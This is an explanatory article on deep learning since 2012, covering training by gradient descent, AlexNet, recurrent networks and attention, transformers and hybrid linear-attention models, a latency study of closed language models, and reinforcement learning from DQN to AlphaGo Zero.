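# Progress in deep learning since 2012 and the methods used to forecast its continuation

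## Background: how neural networks learn and how their progress is measured

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. An engineer sets up a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function does well on the examples. The idea is decades old, but it became the main method of artificial intelligence only after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks have since replaced earlier methods in speech recognition and machine translation, beaten the best human players at Go, and become the basis of chatbots and software agents. Some measures of this progress have risen so steadily that researchers extrapolate them to forecast what later systems will be able to do.

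### Networks, parameters and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, which loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. In a network for photographs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The edge detectors emerge from training rather than being written by programmers.

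The weights, together with a few similar constants, are the network's parameters. Training needs a number that expresses how badly the current parameters do, and that number is the loss. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022), in *Ten Years after ImageNet*, write it as an average over the training examples:

L(w) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ )

Here w stands for all the parameters, f for the network, xᵢ for one of the N inputs, and yᵢ for the output the network should produce from xᵢ. The function ℓ gives the penalty for a single example, such as the square of the difference between the network's output and yᵢ.

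Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter, it calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased by a tiny amount. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review in *Nature* compares the parameters to knobs and the loss to a hilly landscape in which each step leads downhill.

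For example, suppose a network has a single parameter, w, that multiplies its input, and an input of 2 should give 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is −16, so increasing w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to 2.07. The steps get smaller as w approaches 3, where the slope is zero and the output is correct.

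Real networks adjust millions or billions of parameters at once. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this practical by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output back to the input, to calculate every slope in one pass. Programs also save computation by estimating the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time, a variant called stochastic gradient descent. After training, engineers measure the network on a test set, a separate collection of examples not used in training, because a large network can do well on its training examples just by memorising them.

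In supervised learning, people supply the right answers in advance, for instance by labeling a photograph "leopard". This was the dominant form of deep learning in 2012.

### AlexNet and ImageNet

Researchers could already train small networks this way in the 1980s, but networks with many layers gave disappointing results. One reason was a shortage of computing power, and few people estimated its size correctly. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, the Google engineer Jeffrey Dean (2022) recalls writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training a network with 64 processors instead of one, believing this would open up more interesting problems. He writes that about a million times more computing power was actually needed. Labelled data were also scarce, and most collections of labelled images held only tens of thousands of pictures.

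ImageNet increased the supply of training data with over 15 million images from the web in roughly 22,000 categories, labeled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. An annual contest used a subset with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.

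AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had eight layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect a pattern wherever the pattern appears. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Graphics cards suit training because it consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the cards do many multiplications at once.

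The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole of ImageNet. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, which used hand-designed image features, so averaging explains little of the gap.

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion FLOP to classify a picture. Finding the slopes for gradient descent takes about twice as many more, bringing the total to roughly 4.3 billion per training picture. The network went through the 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times, which required about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's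 company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if one simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. The error rate did fall by a further factor of three by 2015, but in an epilogue to a later reprint the three researchers credit this to more layers and "a host of technical advances" as well as better hardware.

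### Self-learning

Supervised learning is limited by the number of labels people can write. Self-learning, a loose term for learning without human-written labels, takes two forms.

In self-supervised learning, the target is part of the data. Chawla and colleagues give the example of a sentence about programming, "Julia is a better language than Python." A program hides the word "language" and the network has to predict it. The loss compares the prediction with the hidden word, and gradient descent works as before. Any stretch of text can provide targets in this way.

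In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. The rules of the game determine the winner, and the result takes the place of a label. Self-play is usually a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, so self-learning and reinforcement learning overlap.

Both forms still depend on people to some extent. Self-supervised networks mostly learn from text and pictures that people made, and self-play needs a game with a clear result. The term "self-learning" has no agreed technical meaning. Some writers apply it to programs that keep adapting after release, or to AI systems that help design their successors, and these are different matters.

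Researchers' views on the value of learning without labels have changed considerably. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected it to help but left it out to keep their experiments simple. Three years later, LeCun and colleagues wrote that pre-training without labels had turned out to be necessary only for small datasets. That was a fair summary of work on labelled images and speech at the time, but within a few years self-supervised training on very large amounts of text had become the standard first stage for language models.

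### Three meanings of progress

Progress in AI can mean a higher score on a fixed test, the same score with fewer resources, or the ability to handle a wider range of tasks.

Test scores are the easiest measure of progress to report but the hardest to add up, because equal gains can represent very different improvements. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The first cuts the error rate by a factor of about 500, and the second by a factor of less than two. Tests also become less useful once programs reach human level. By Hernandez and Brown's account, this took 15 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a language test.

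Efficiency measures avoid part of this problem by holding the score constant and comparing the training compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown found that in 2019 the most efficient network reached AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet.

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can perform. AlexNet could only choose among 1,000 labels for a picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls some systems general-purpose because they perform a variety of tasks, such as summarising text, generating images and writing code. Breadth has no natural unit, because the number of tasks a system can perform depends on how tasks are divided.

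A network can make one of these kinds of progress without the others. VGG-11, an image network from 2014, scored much higher than AlexNet but was less efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown retrained both networks, VGG-11 finished with a top-5 accuracy of 86.8%, against 79.0% for AlexNet. But VGG-11 needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's level. It took 12 passes through the data instead of 90, but used more than ten times as many operations on each picture. SqueezeNet, a network from 2016, improved mainly in efficiency. Its final accuracy of 80.6% was barely above AlexNet's, but it reached AlexNet's level with between a quarter and a third of the compute. Neither network gained breadth, since both still sorted pictures into the same 1,000 categories.

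Efficiency figures also give no value to the first appearance of a capability, because they compare two ways of doing something that was already possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a scaled-up version of DQN, a 2013 network that played Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute to match the Go program AlphaGo. Nobody ran that experiment, but OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a shorter account of the same research, concludes that new capabilities generally represent more conceptual progress than the measured savings do. This is an expert judgement that the efficiency data cannot confirm or refute.

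### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it multiplies by g each year, then after t years it has grown by a factor of gᵗ. The doubling time is the time it takes to double, and it follows from g:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the growth of training compute for leading language models as 5× a year since 2020. With g = 5 the formula gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months.

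A doubling time can also be converted into a total gain. OpenAI uses "Moore's law" to mean the long-observed trend of computation per dollar doubling every two years. Seven years contain 3.5 such doublings, which multiply to a gain of about 11-fold (2³·⁵). Hernandez and Brown compare this figure with their 44-fold gain in efficiency over the same seven years.

Plots of such quantities normally use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, usually ten. The training compute of AlexNet and Grok 4 is nine steps apart on this axis, whereas on an ordinary axis tall enough for Grok 4, AlexNet's would be indistinguishable from zero. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the growth rate has changed. A quantity that grows 5× a year rises 0.7 steps a year, because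 10⁰·⁷ is about 5.

Small differences in the growth rate compound into large ones over several years. Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth has a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. After five years, growth of 4× a year multiplies the starting value by 1,024, while growth of 6× a year multiplies it by 7,776.

### Timeline

| Date | Line of work | Event |
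|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Starting point | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest with supervised learning |
| 2013 | Reinforcement learning | DQN learns to play Atari games from the screen image and the score |
| 2014 | Recurrent networks | Networks of the LSTM type, which read a sentence word by word, translate English into French |
| 2016 | Reinforcement learning | AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
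| 2017 | Recurrent networks | Google researchers publish the transformer, a design without recurrence that later displaces the LSTM |
| 2017 | Self-learning | AlphaGo Zero learns Go by self-play, without records of human games |
| 2018 | Pre-trained models | Google's BERT trains on sentences with hidden words, after which users adapt it to many language tasks |
| 2018 | Self-learning | AlphaZero masters chess, shogi and Go with one self-play method |
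| 2020 | Pre-trained models | OpenAI's GPT-3 performs new tasks from a few examples in its input |
| 2022 | Pre-trained models | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| September 2024 | Reinforcement learning on pre-trained models | OpenAI introduces o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models by Epoch AI's account |
| 2025 | Reinforcement learning on pre-trained models | Gains come increasingly from training after the pre-training stage and from extra compute during use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

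## Recurrent neural networks and the shift to attention

A network like AlexNet takes an input of fixed size, such as an image with a set number of pixels, but sentences and recordings vary in length, and the order of their parts matters. In the mid-2010s, researchers usually handled them with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each step to the next. The transformer, a 2017 design without this memory, replaced RNNs in most work on language. In 2025 and 2026, several large language models used recurrent layers again because these layers need less computation to process very long texts.

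### Recurrence and vanishing gradients

An RNN applies the same update at every step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, such as a word represented as a list of numbers. The hidden state hₜ is another list of numbers, which serves as the memory. In a plain RNN, f multiplies xₜ and hₜ₋₁ each by its own table of weights, adds the results and squeezes each sum into a fixed range. The weights are the same at every step, so one network can process 5 words or 500. The hidden state stays the same size regardless of the input's length.

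To train an RNN, a program treats the steps as the layers of a very deep network and runs backpropagation from the last step to the first. The slope for an early word is a product with one factor for each step in between. If each factor is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Gradient descent then barely adjusts the weights in response to the early word, and the network never learns to use it, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. Factors of 1.1 cause the opposite problem, an exploding gradient, because their product over 100 steps is almost 14,000. In a real network the factors are tables of numbers that change from step to step, but they compound in the same way.

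Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It has a second memory, the cell, with its own update:

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ

The new content, gₜ, comes from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate fₜ (a later addition to the design) and the input gate iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. When fₜ = 1 and iₜ = 0, the cell keeps its old value, and the factor in the backward product along the cell is 1 instead of 0.9. Even a forget gate of 0.999 preserves 90% of the signal over 100 steps. An output gate controls how much of the cell enters the hidden state. All the gates have trainable weights, so the network learns what to store and when to erase it.

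### Speech recognition and the first translation networks

The gates made a large difference in speech recognition. In *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) trained networks to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, on TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. A plain three-layer RNN with 3.7 million weights had an error rate of 37.6%, while a three-layer LSTM with 3.8 million weights had an error rate of 18.6%. Their best network reached 17.7%, the lowest on record at the time.

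Adding depth also helped. Going from one LSTM layer to five cut the error from 23.9% to 18.4%, while widening a single layer until it had as many weights as the three-layer network only cut it to 23.0%. Graves and colleagues trained the plain RNN without the random noise they used for most of the LSTMs, because it failed to learn with noise. They also ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance, but the 19-point gap between the plain RNN and the LSTM is hard to explain that way.

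Progress on TIMIT continued for years. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008) reported an error rate of 24.6% for a single recurrent network. A decade later, *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka, 2018) reported 14.84% for a combination of several recurrent networks.

Translation is harder for an RNN because the output can differ from the input in both length and word order. Sequence-to-sequence learning solves this with two networks. An encoder processes the source sentence, and its final state becomes the starting point of a decoder, which generates the translation word by word. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that during training, the decoder receives the correct translation as its input, and the error passes back through both networks.

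In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) built a translation system from two four-layer LSTMs and tested it on English-to-French translation. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human one. Five of their networks combined scored 34.8, while a phrase-based system, which assembles translations from a large table of word sequences, scored 33.3. A single network scored only 30.6, and the best system on this test scored 37.0.

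Even LSTMs had trouble learning relationships between words that were far apart. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the order of the English words in an English-to-French translation task, a single network's BLEU score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first English words closer to the first French ones, which gives training some easy links to learn first. The researchers thought this caused the improvement but had no complete explanation.

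### The memory bottleneck and attention

In this design the whole source sentence has to pass through the encoder's final state, which for Sutskever and colleagues was 8,000 numbers regardless of sentence length. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this limited the quality of long translations, and their own encoder–decoder got much worse as sentences grew longer. One test sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker", which the model translated into French as "based on his state of health".

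Their solution, attention, keeps the encoder's state for every source word, h₁ to hₙ, instead of only the last. Before writing word i, the decoder goes through three steps. It gives each source position j a score that depends on the decoder's own previous state, sᵢ₋₁:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

And it takes the weighted average of the encoder's states:

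contextᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The scoring function a is a small network trained together with the rest of the model. For a source sentence of three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder therefore uses mostly the first word and a little of the others. When the decoder translated "European Economic Area" into French, the largest weight was first on "Area" and then moved backwards through the phrase, as French word order requires.

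The network scored 26.75 BLEU with attention and 17.82 without it. A version with attention that had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the version without attention that had trained on sentences of up to 50. Sutskever and colleagues, however, reported little trouble with long sentences despite not using attention. The sentence length a fixed-size memory can handle depends on its size, and theirs was several times larger. They also reversed the word order of the input, so the two results are compatible.

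Google's 2016 translation system combined LSTMs and attention on a much larger scale. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a model with eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Training on a public English–French dataset took six days on 96 graphics cards. The paper reports about 60% fewer translation errors than Google's phrase-based system, a figure based on ratings rather than a count of mistakes. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the percentage is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50, which closed 87% of the gap. For English to Chinese, the new system closed 58%. The raters saw 500 isolated and fairly simple sentences per language pair, and Wu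 and colleagues left longer texts for later work.

The same team found that extra tuning with reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Small differences in BLEU are thus poor evidence of better translation.

### The transformer

Training an RNN is slow because each hidden state hₜ depends on the previous one, hₜ₋₁. A program can convert all the words of a sentence into numbers at once, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, but it has to calculate the hidden states one after another. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and extra processors cannot reduce the number of sequential steps.

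Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer, every position in a text produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the network multiplies its query with the keys of the other positions to get scores, turns the scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the values:

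Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per position, and softmax converts scores to weights as before. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The formula does not account for word order, so the network adds a numerical code for each position to the input. When the network is learning to generate text, a mask hides the words that come after each position, so it can train on predicting every word of a sentence at the same time.

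Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a sequence of n positions, each represented by d numbers:

| | Self-attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | proportional to n²·d | proportional to n·d² |
| Steps that must happen in order | a constant number | proportional to n |
| Longest path between two positions | a constant number of steps | proportional to n |

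For a sentence of 50 words and d = 512, the formulas give 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. The two counts are equal at 512 words, and at a million words self-attention needs almost 2,000 times as many operations as recurrence.

The transformer clearly outperformed earlier networks at translation, which involves short sentences. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, over two points more than the best earlier combination of networks. On English to French it scored 41.8 after training for three and a half days on eight graphics cards, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single Google LSTM model had used 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, six times as much, to reach 39.9. ELMo, a well-known language model of 2018, still consisted of LSTMs, but the large language models that followed were transformers.

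The computation required for attention grows with the square of the input length, which mattered more as inputs got longer. By 2026 some language models accepted a million tokens (words and pieces of words). A transformer must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while generating text, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

### The return of recurrence

Linear attention avoids both problems by leaving out the softmax. The output at step t is then a plain sum over the earlier positions, Σⱼ (qₜ·kⱼ) vⱼ, and this is equal to (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qₜ. The part in brackets does not involve the current query, so a program can keep it as a running total:

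Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ
outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

This model is an RNN, because each new value of its table S depends only on the previous value and the current input. S has a fixed size, so memory use stays constant however long the text becomes, as *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) points out.

State-space models such as Mamba, from 2023, have a similar update, hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, in which aₜ and bₜ depend on the current input but not on the earlier state. Two consecutive steps give h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the merged pairs, and so process 1,024 steps in about 10 rounds. An LSTM's steps can't be merged this way because its gates depend nonlinearly on the previous hidden state. The newer recurrent layers can thus be trained in parallel, which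 is what made the transformer attractive.

Plain linear attention only adds to its memory, so old and new content accumulate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, corrects the memory. For each token, it looks up the value already stored under the token's key, compares it with the new value and adds the difference. If the memory returns 3 for a key and the new value is 5, plain linear attention adds 5 and will return 8 next time, whereas a full correction adds 2 and will return 5.

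KDA also lets old content fade, much like the LSTM's forget gate. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), KDA's predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, shrinks the whole memory by one factor, while KDA has a separate factor for each dimension of the key. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in a direct comparison using models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to KDA improved mathematics scores by about two to six points.

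A fixed-size memory still cannot hold every detail of a long text. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer describes the memory in Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest model, as one table of 128 × 128 numbers for each attention head. Attention heads are attention operations that run side by side in a layer. Because of this limit, developers mix fixed-memory layers with full-attention layers, which preserve the ability to retrieve exact details from far back, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists combinations of attention and state-space layers from 2023 onward, including Jamba and a hybrid version of Mamba-2.

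A common ratio is three linear-attention layers to one full-attention layer. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 60 layers, 15 of which use full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Kimi K3 has 69 linear-attention (KDA) layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. A three-to-one ratio cuts the quadratic part of the computation to about a quarter of what it would be if every layer used full attention.

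It is less certain whether hybrids also perform better. The Kimi Team's *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports that a hybrid with KDA beat full attention in like-for-like tests on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. This is the developer's own comparison, and the *AliceAI* tests do not check it because they compared KDA only with another linear method.

### Epoch AI's latency measurements

Developers of closed models rarely disclose such details. In September 2026, Epoch AI tried to infer something about them from waiting times. It did the study because OpenAI charged double for input when a prompt exceeded 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charged the same rate at any length.

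The researchers measured the time from sending a prompt to receiving the first piece of the answer. During this time the model has to process the whole prompt, so full attention should make the delay curve upward as prompts get longer, and recurrent layers should keep it close to a straight line. The prompts contained between 50,000 and 900,000 tokens, mostly text from old books, and asked for the single word "OK". A different 16-digit number near the start of each prompt prevented the servers from reusing earlier work. The researchers shuffled long and short prompts together so that a busy period would not distort just one length. They sent 262 requests and fitted this curve to each model:

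T = α + βx + γx²

T is the delay in seconds, x the prompt length in millions of tokens and γ the amount of curvature. The intervals come from a second fit that also limits the influence of outliers.

| Model | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
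| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

By these curves, going from 400,000 to 800,000 tokens raises Terra's delay from 4.2 to 10.2 seconds, a factor of 2.5, and Sonnet's from 5.7 to 10.8 seconds, a factor of 1.9. Terra is still slightly faster at 800,000 tokens, so its faster-growing delay would be a serious handicap only for much longer prompts. At 10 million tokens, the fits imply that another 10,000 tokens would add 1.66 seconds for Terra and 0.13 seconds for Sonnet, but that length is more than ten times beyond the measured range.

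The difference between Sonnet and the two GPT models is solid and held up under two other statistical treatments of the noise. The evidence from Opus is much weaker, because the interval for γ includes both zero and Terra's value.

Epoch AI reasonably concludes that full attention probably plays a much smaller part in the Claude models, but the curves cannot show what the models use instead. Sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on a fixed number of recent ones, also gives a straight line without any recurrence. The delay also depends on network traffic, queues and how the provider assigns requests to computers, and a provider that gave more processors to longer prompts could flatten the curve. In later measurements, γ fell sharply between two versions of one model, from 11.70 for GPT-6 Sol to 4.77 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Either a new architecture or a change in how OpenAI runs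 the model could explain the drop.

### Is written reasoning a form of recurrence?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, as it did when the 2017 transformer wrote translations, so the text works as a kind of memory. In an example from Kimi K3's model card, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but gives only three in its answer. If the user then asks for the other two, the model can recover them only if the software passes the earlier reasoning back to it. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that answer quality may become highly unstable when software fails to do this.

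A model that reasons in writing feeds its output back in as input, but this loop does not make it an RNN. The text grows with every token, and full attention can draw directly on any earlier part of it, whereas an RNN has only its fixed-size state. The loop also exists only while the model writes. In pre-training, the earlier words come from existing documents, so the program can process all positions at once, as it also does with a user's prompt. Defining an RNN as any system whose output returns as input would include written reasoning, but it would no longer separate designs whose memory grows from those whose memory does not, and that difference determines how much computation they need on long texts.

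Software around a model can make the whole system recurrent. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex condenses its working text before the text reaches 272,000 tokens. If each summary has a limited length and depends only on the previous summary and the work done since, the agent follows hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), with the summary as the hidden state and the model as f. It then has the weakness of the 2014 translation networks, because later steps cannot use any detail missing from the summary.

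## Reinforcement learning and self-play in games

Unlike the networks described so far, which learn from examples that exist before training starts, a system trained with reinforcement learning (RL) produces its own examples by acting and observing what happens. Between 2013 and 2019, neural networks trained with RL progressed from playing Atari video games to beating world champions at Go and the team game Dota 2. Games suit RL because a computer can play millions of them quickly and determine the winner with certainty. Most practical tasks lack at least one of these advantages, which limited RL's use outside games.

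### Actions, rewards and values

The agent is the system that makes the decisions. At each step it receives the current state of its environment, such as the image on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as moving left. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, such as the points scored. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in a given state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on.

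Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them. Reinforcement learning programs usually give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full value.

Q-learning is an RL method that estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and then always choosing the best action afterwards. It corrects the estimate after every step:

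Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) the highest estimate among the actions available there. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the current estimate for "move left" is 2, the move earns 1 point, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.35 = 2.35. Over many repetitions, a reward raises the estimates of the actions that led to it, one step further back each time.

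An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never learn whether another action was better. A common solution is to take a random action with a small probability, ε, and the action with the highest estimate otherwise.

### DQN and the Atari games

Simple versions of Q-learning keep a table with one entry per state and action. This fails for video games, because an agent rarely sees the same screen twice. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, replaced the table with a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave a convolutional network the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. The network outputs an estimate of Q for each joystick action. The loss is the square of the bracket in the Q-learning formula, so gradient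 descent moves the estimate towards the target.

Earlier combinations of Q-learning and neural networks could become unstable because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the agent's behaviour changes its own training data. For example, if the agent starts to favour moving left, most new examples come from the left of the screen. DQN deals with both problems through experience replay. It stores the last million frames and trains on small random samples from them, so each batch mixes many situations. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

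The 2013 network beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. By 2015, DeepMind had tested DQN on 49 games, using the same design and settings for each. DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 games. On more than half of the 49, it scored above 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks.

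DQN did badly at games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. If the first points require 20 particular actions in a row and the joystick offers 18 choices, random play succeeds about once in 10²⁵ attempts. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), Hosu and Rebedea improved results on two such games by starting the agent from saved points in human play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

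### AlphaGo

The program TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level at backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself. Similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore.

A game of Go lasts about 150 turns, with about 250 legal moves at each, so no computer can check every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo reduced the search with two networks. The policy network proposes likely moves, so the search considers fewer branches. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

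AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions in human games and got 57% of them right, according to a summary of *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. It then improved through reinforcement learning in games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winners of such games. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts the number of self-play games in the hundreds of thousands, while the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* puts it in the tens of millions.

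AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### How search results become training targets

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. It started by playing random moves and knew only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and 1 for the expected result.

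Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Every simulation starts at the current position and follows the moves with the highest sum of two numbers:

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the network assigns to the move, and N is the number of earlier visits. The search visits moves with a high P early. Each visit lowers a move's bonus, so the search turns to other moves unless the results keep Q high. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for each move along the path.

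The visit counts then become the training target. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the search visits them 1,200, 300 and 100 times. The search probabilities, π, are 75%, 19% and 6%. They usually represent stronger play than the network's first guess because they include the results of looking ahead. The program stores π with the position and, after the game, adds the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Gradient descent then reduces this loss:

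loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

If v was 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term is 0.96 in the example and would fall to its minimum of 0.70 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term discourages large weights. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days, and the resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and Schrittwieser's team also trained a network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better after less than 24 hours of training.

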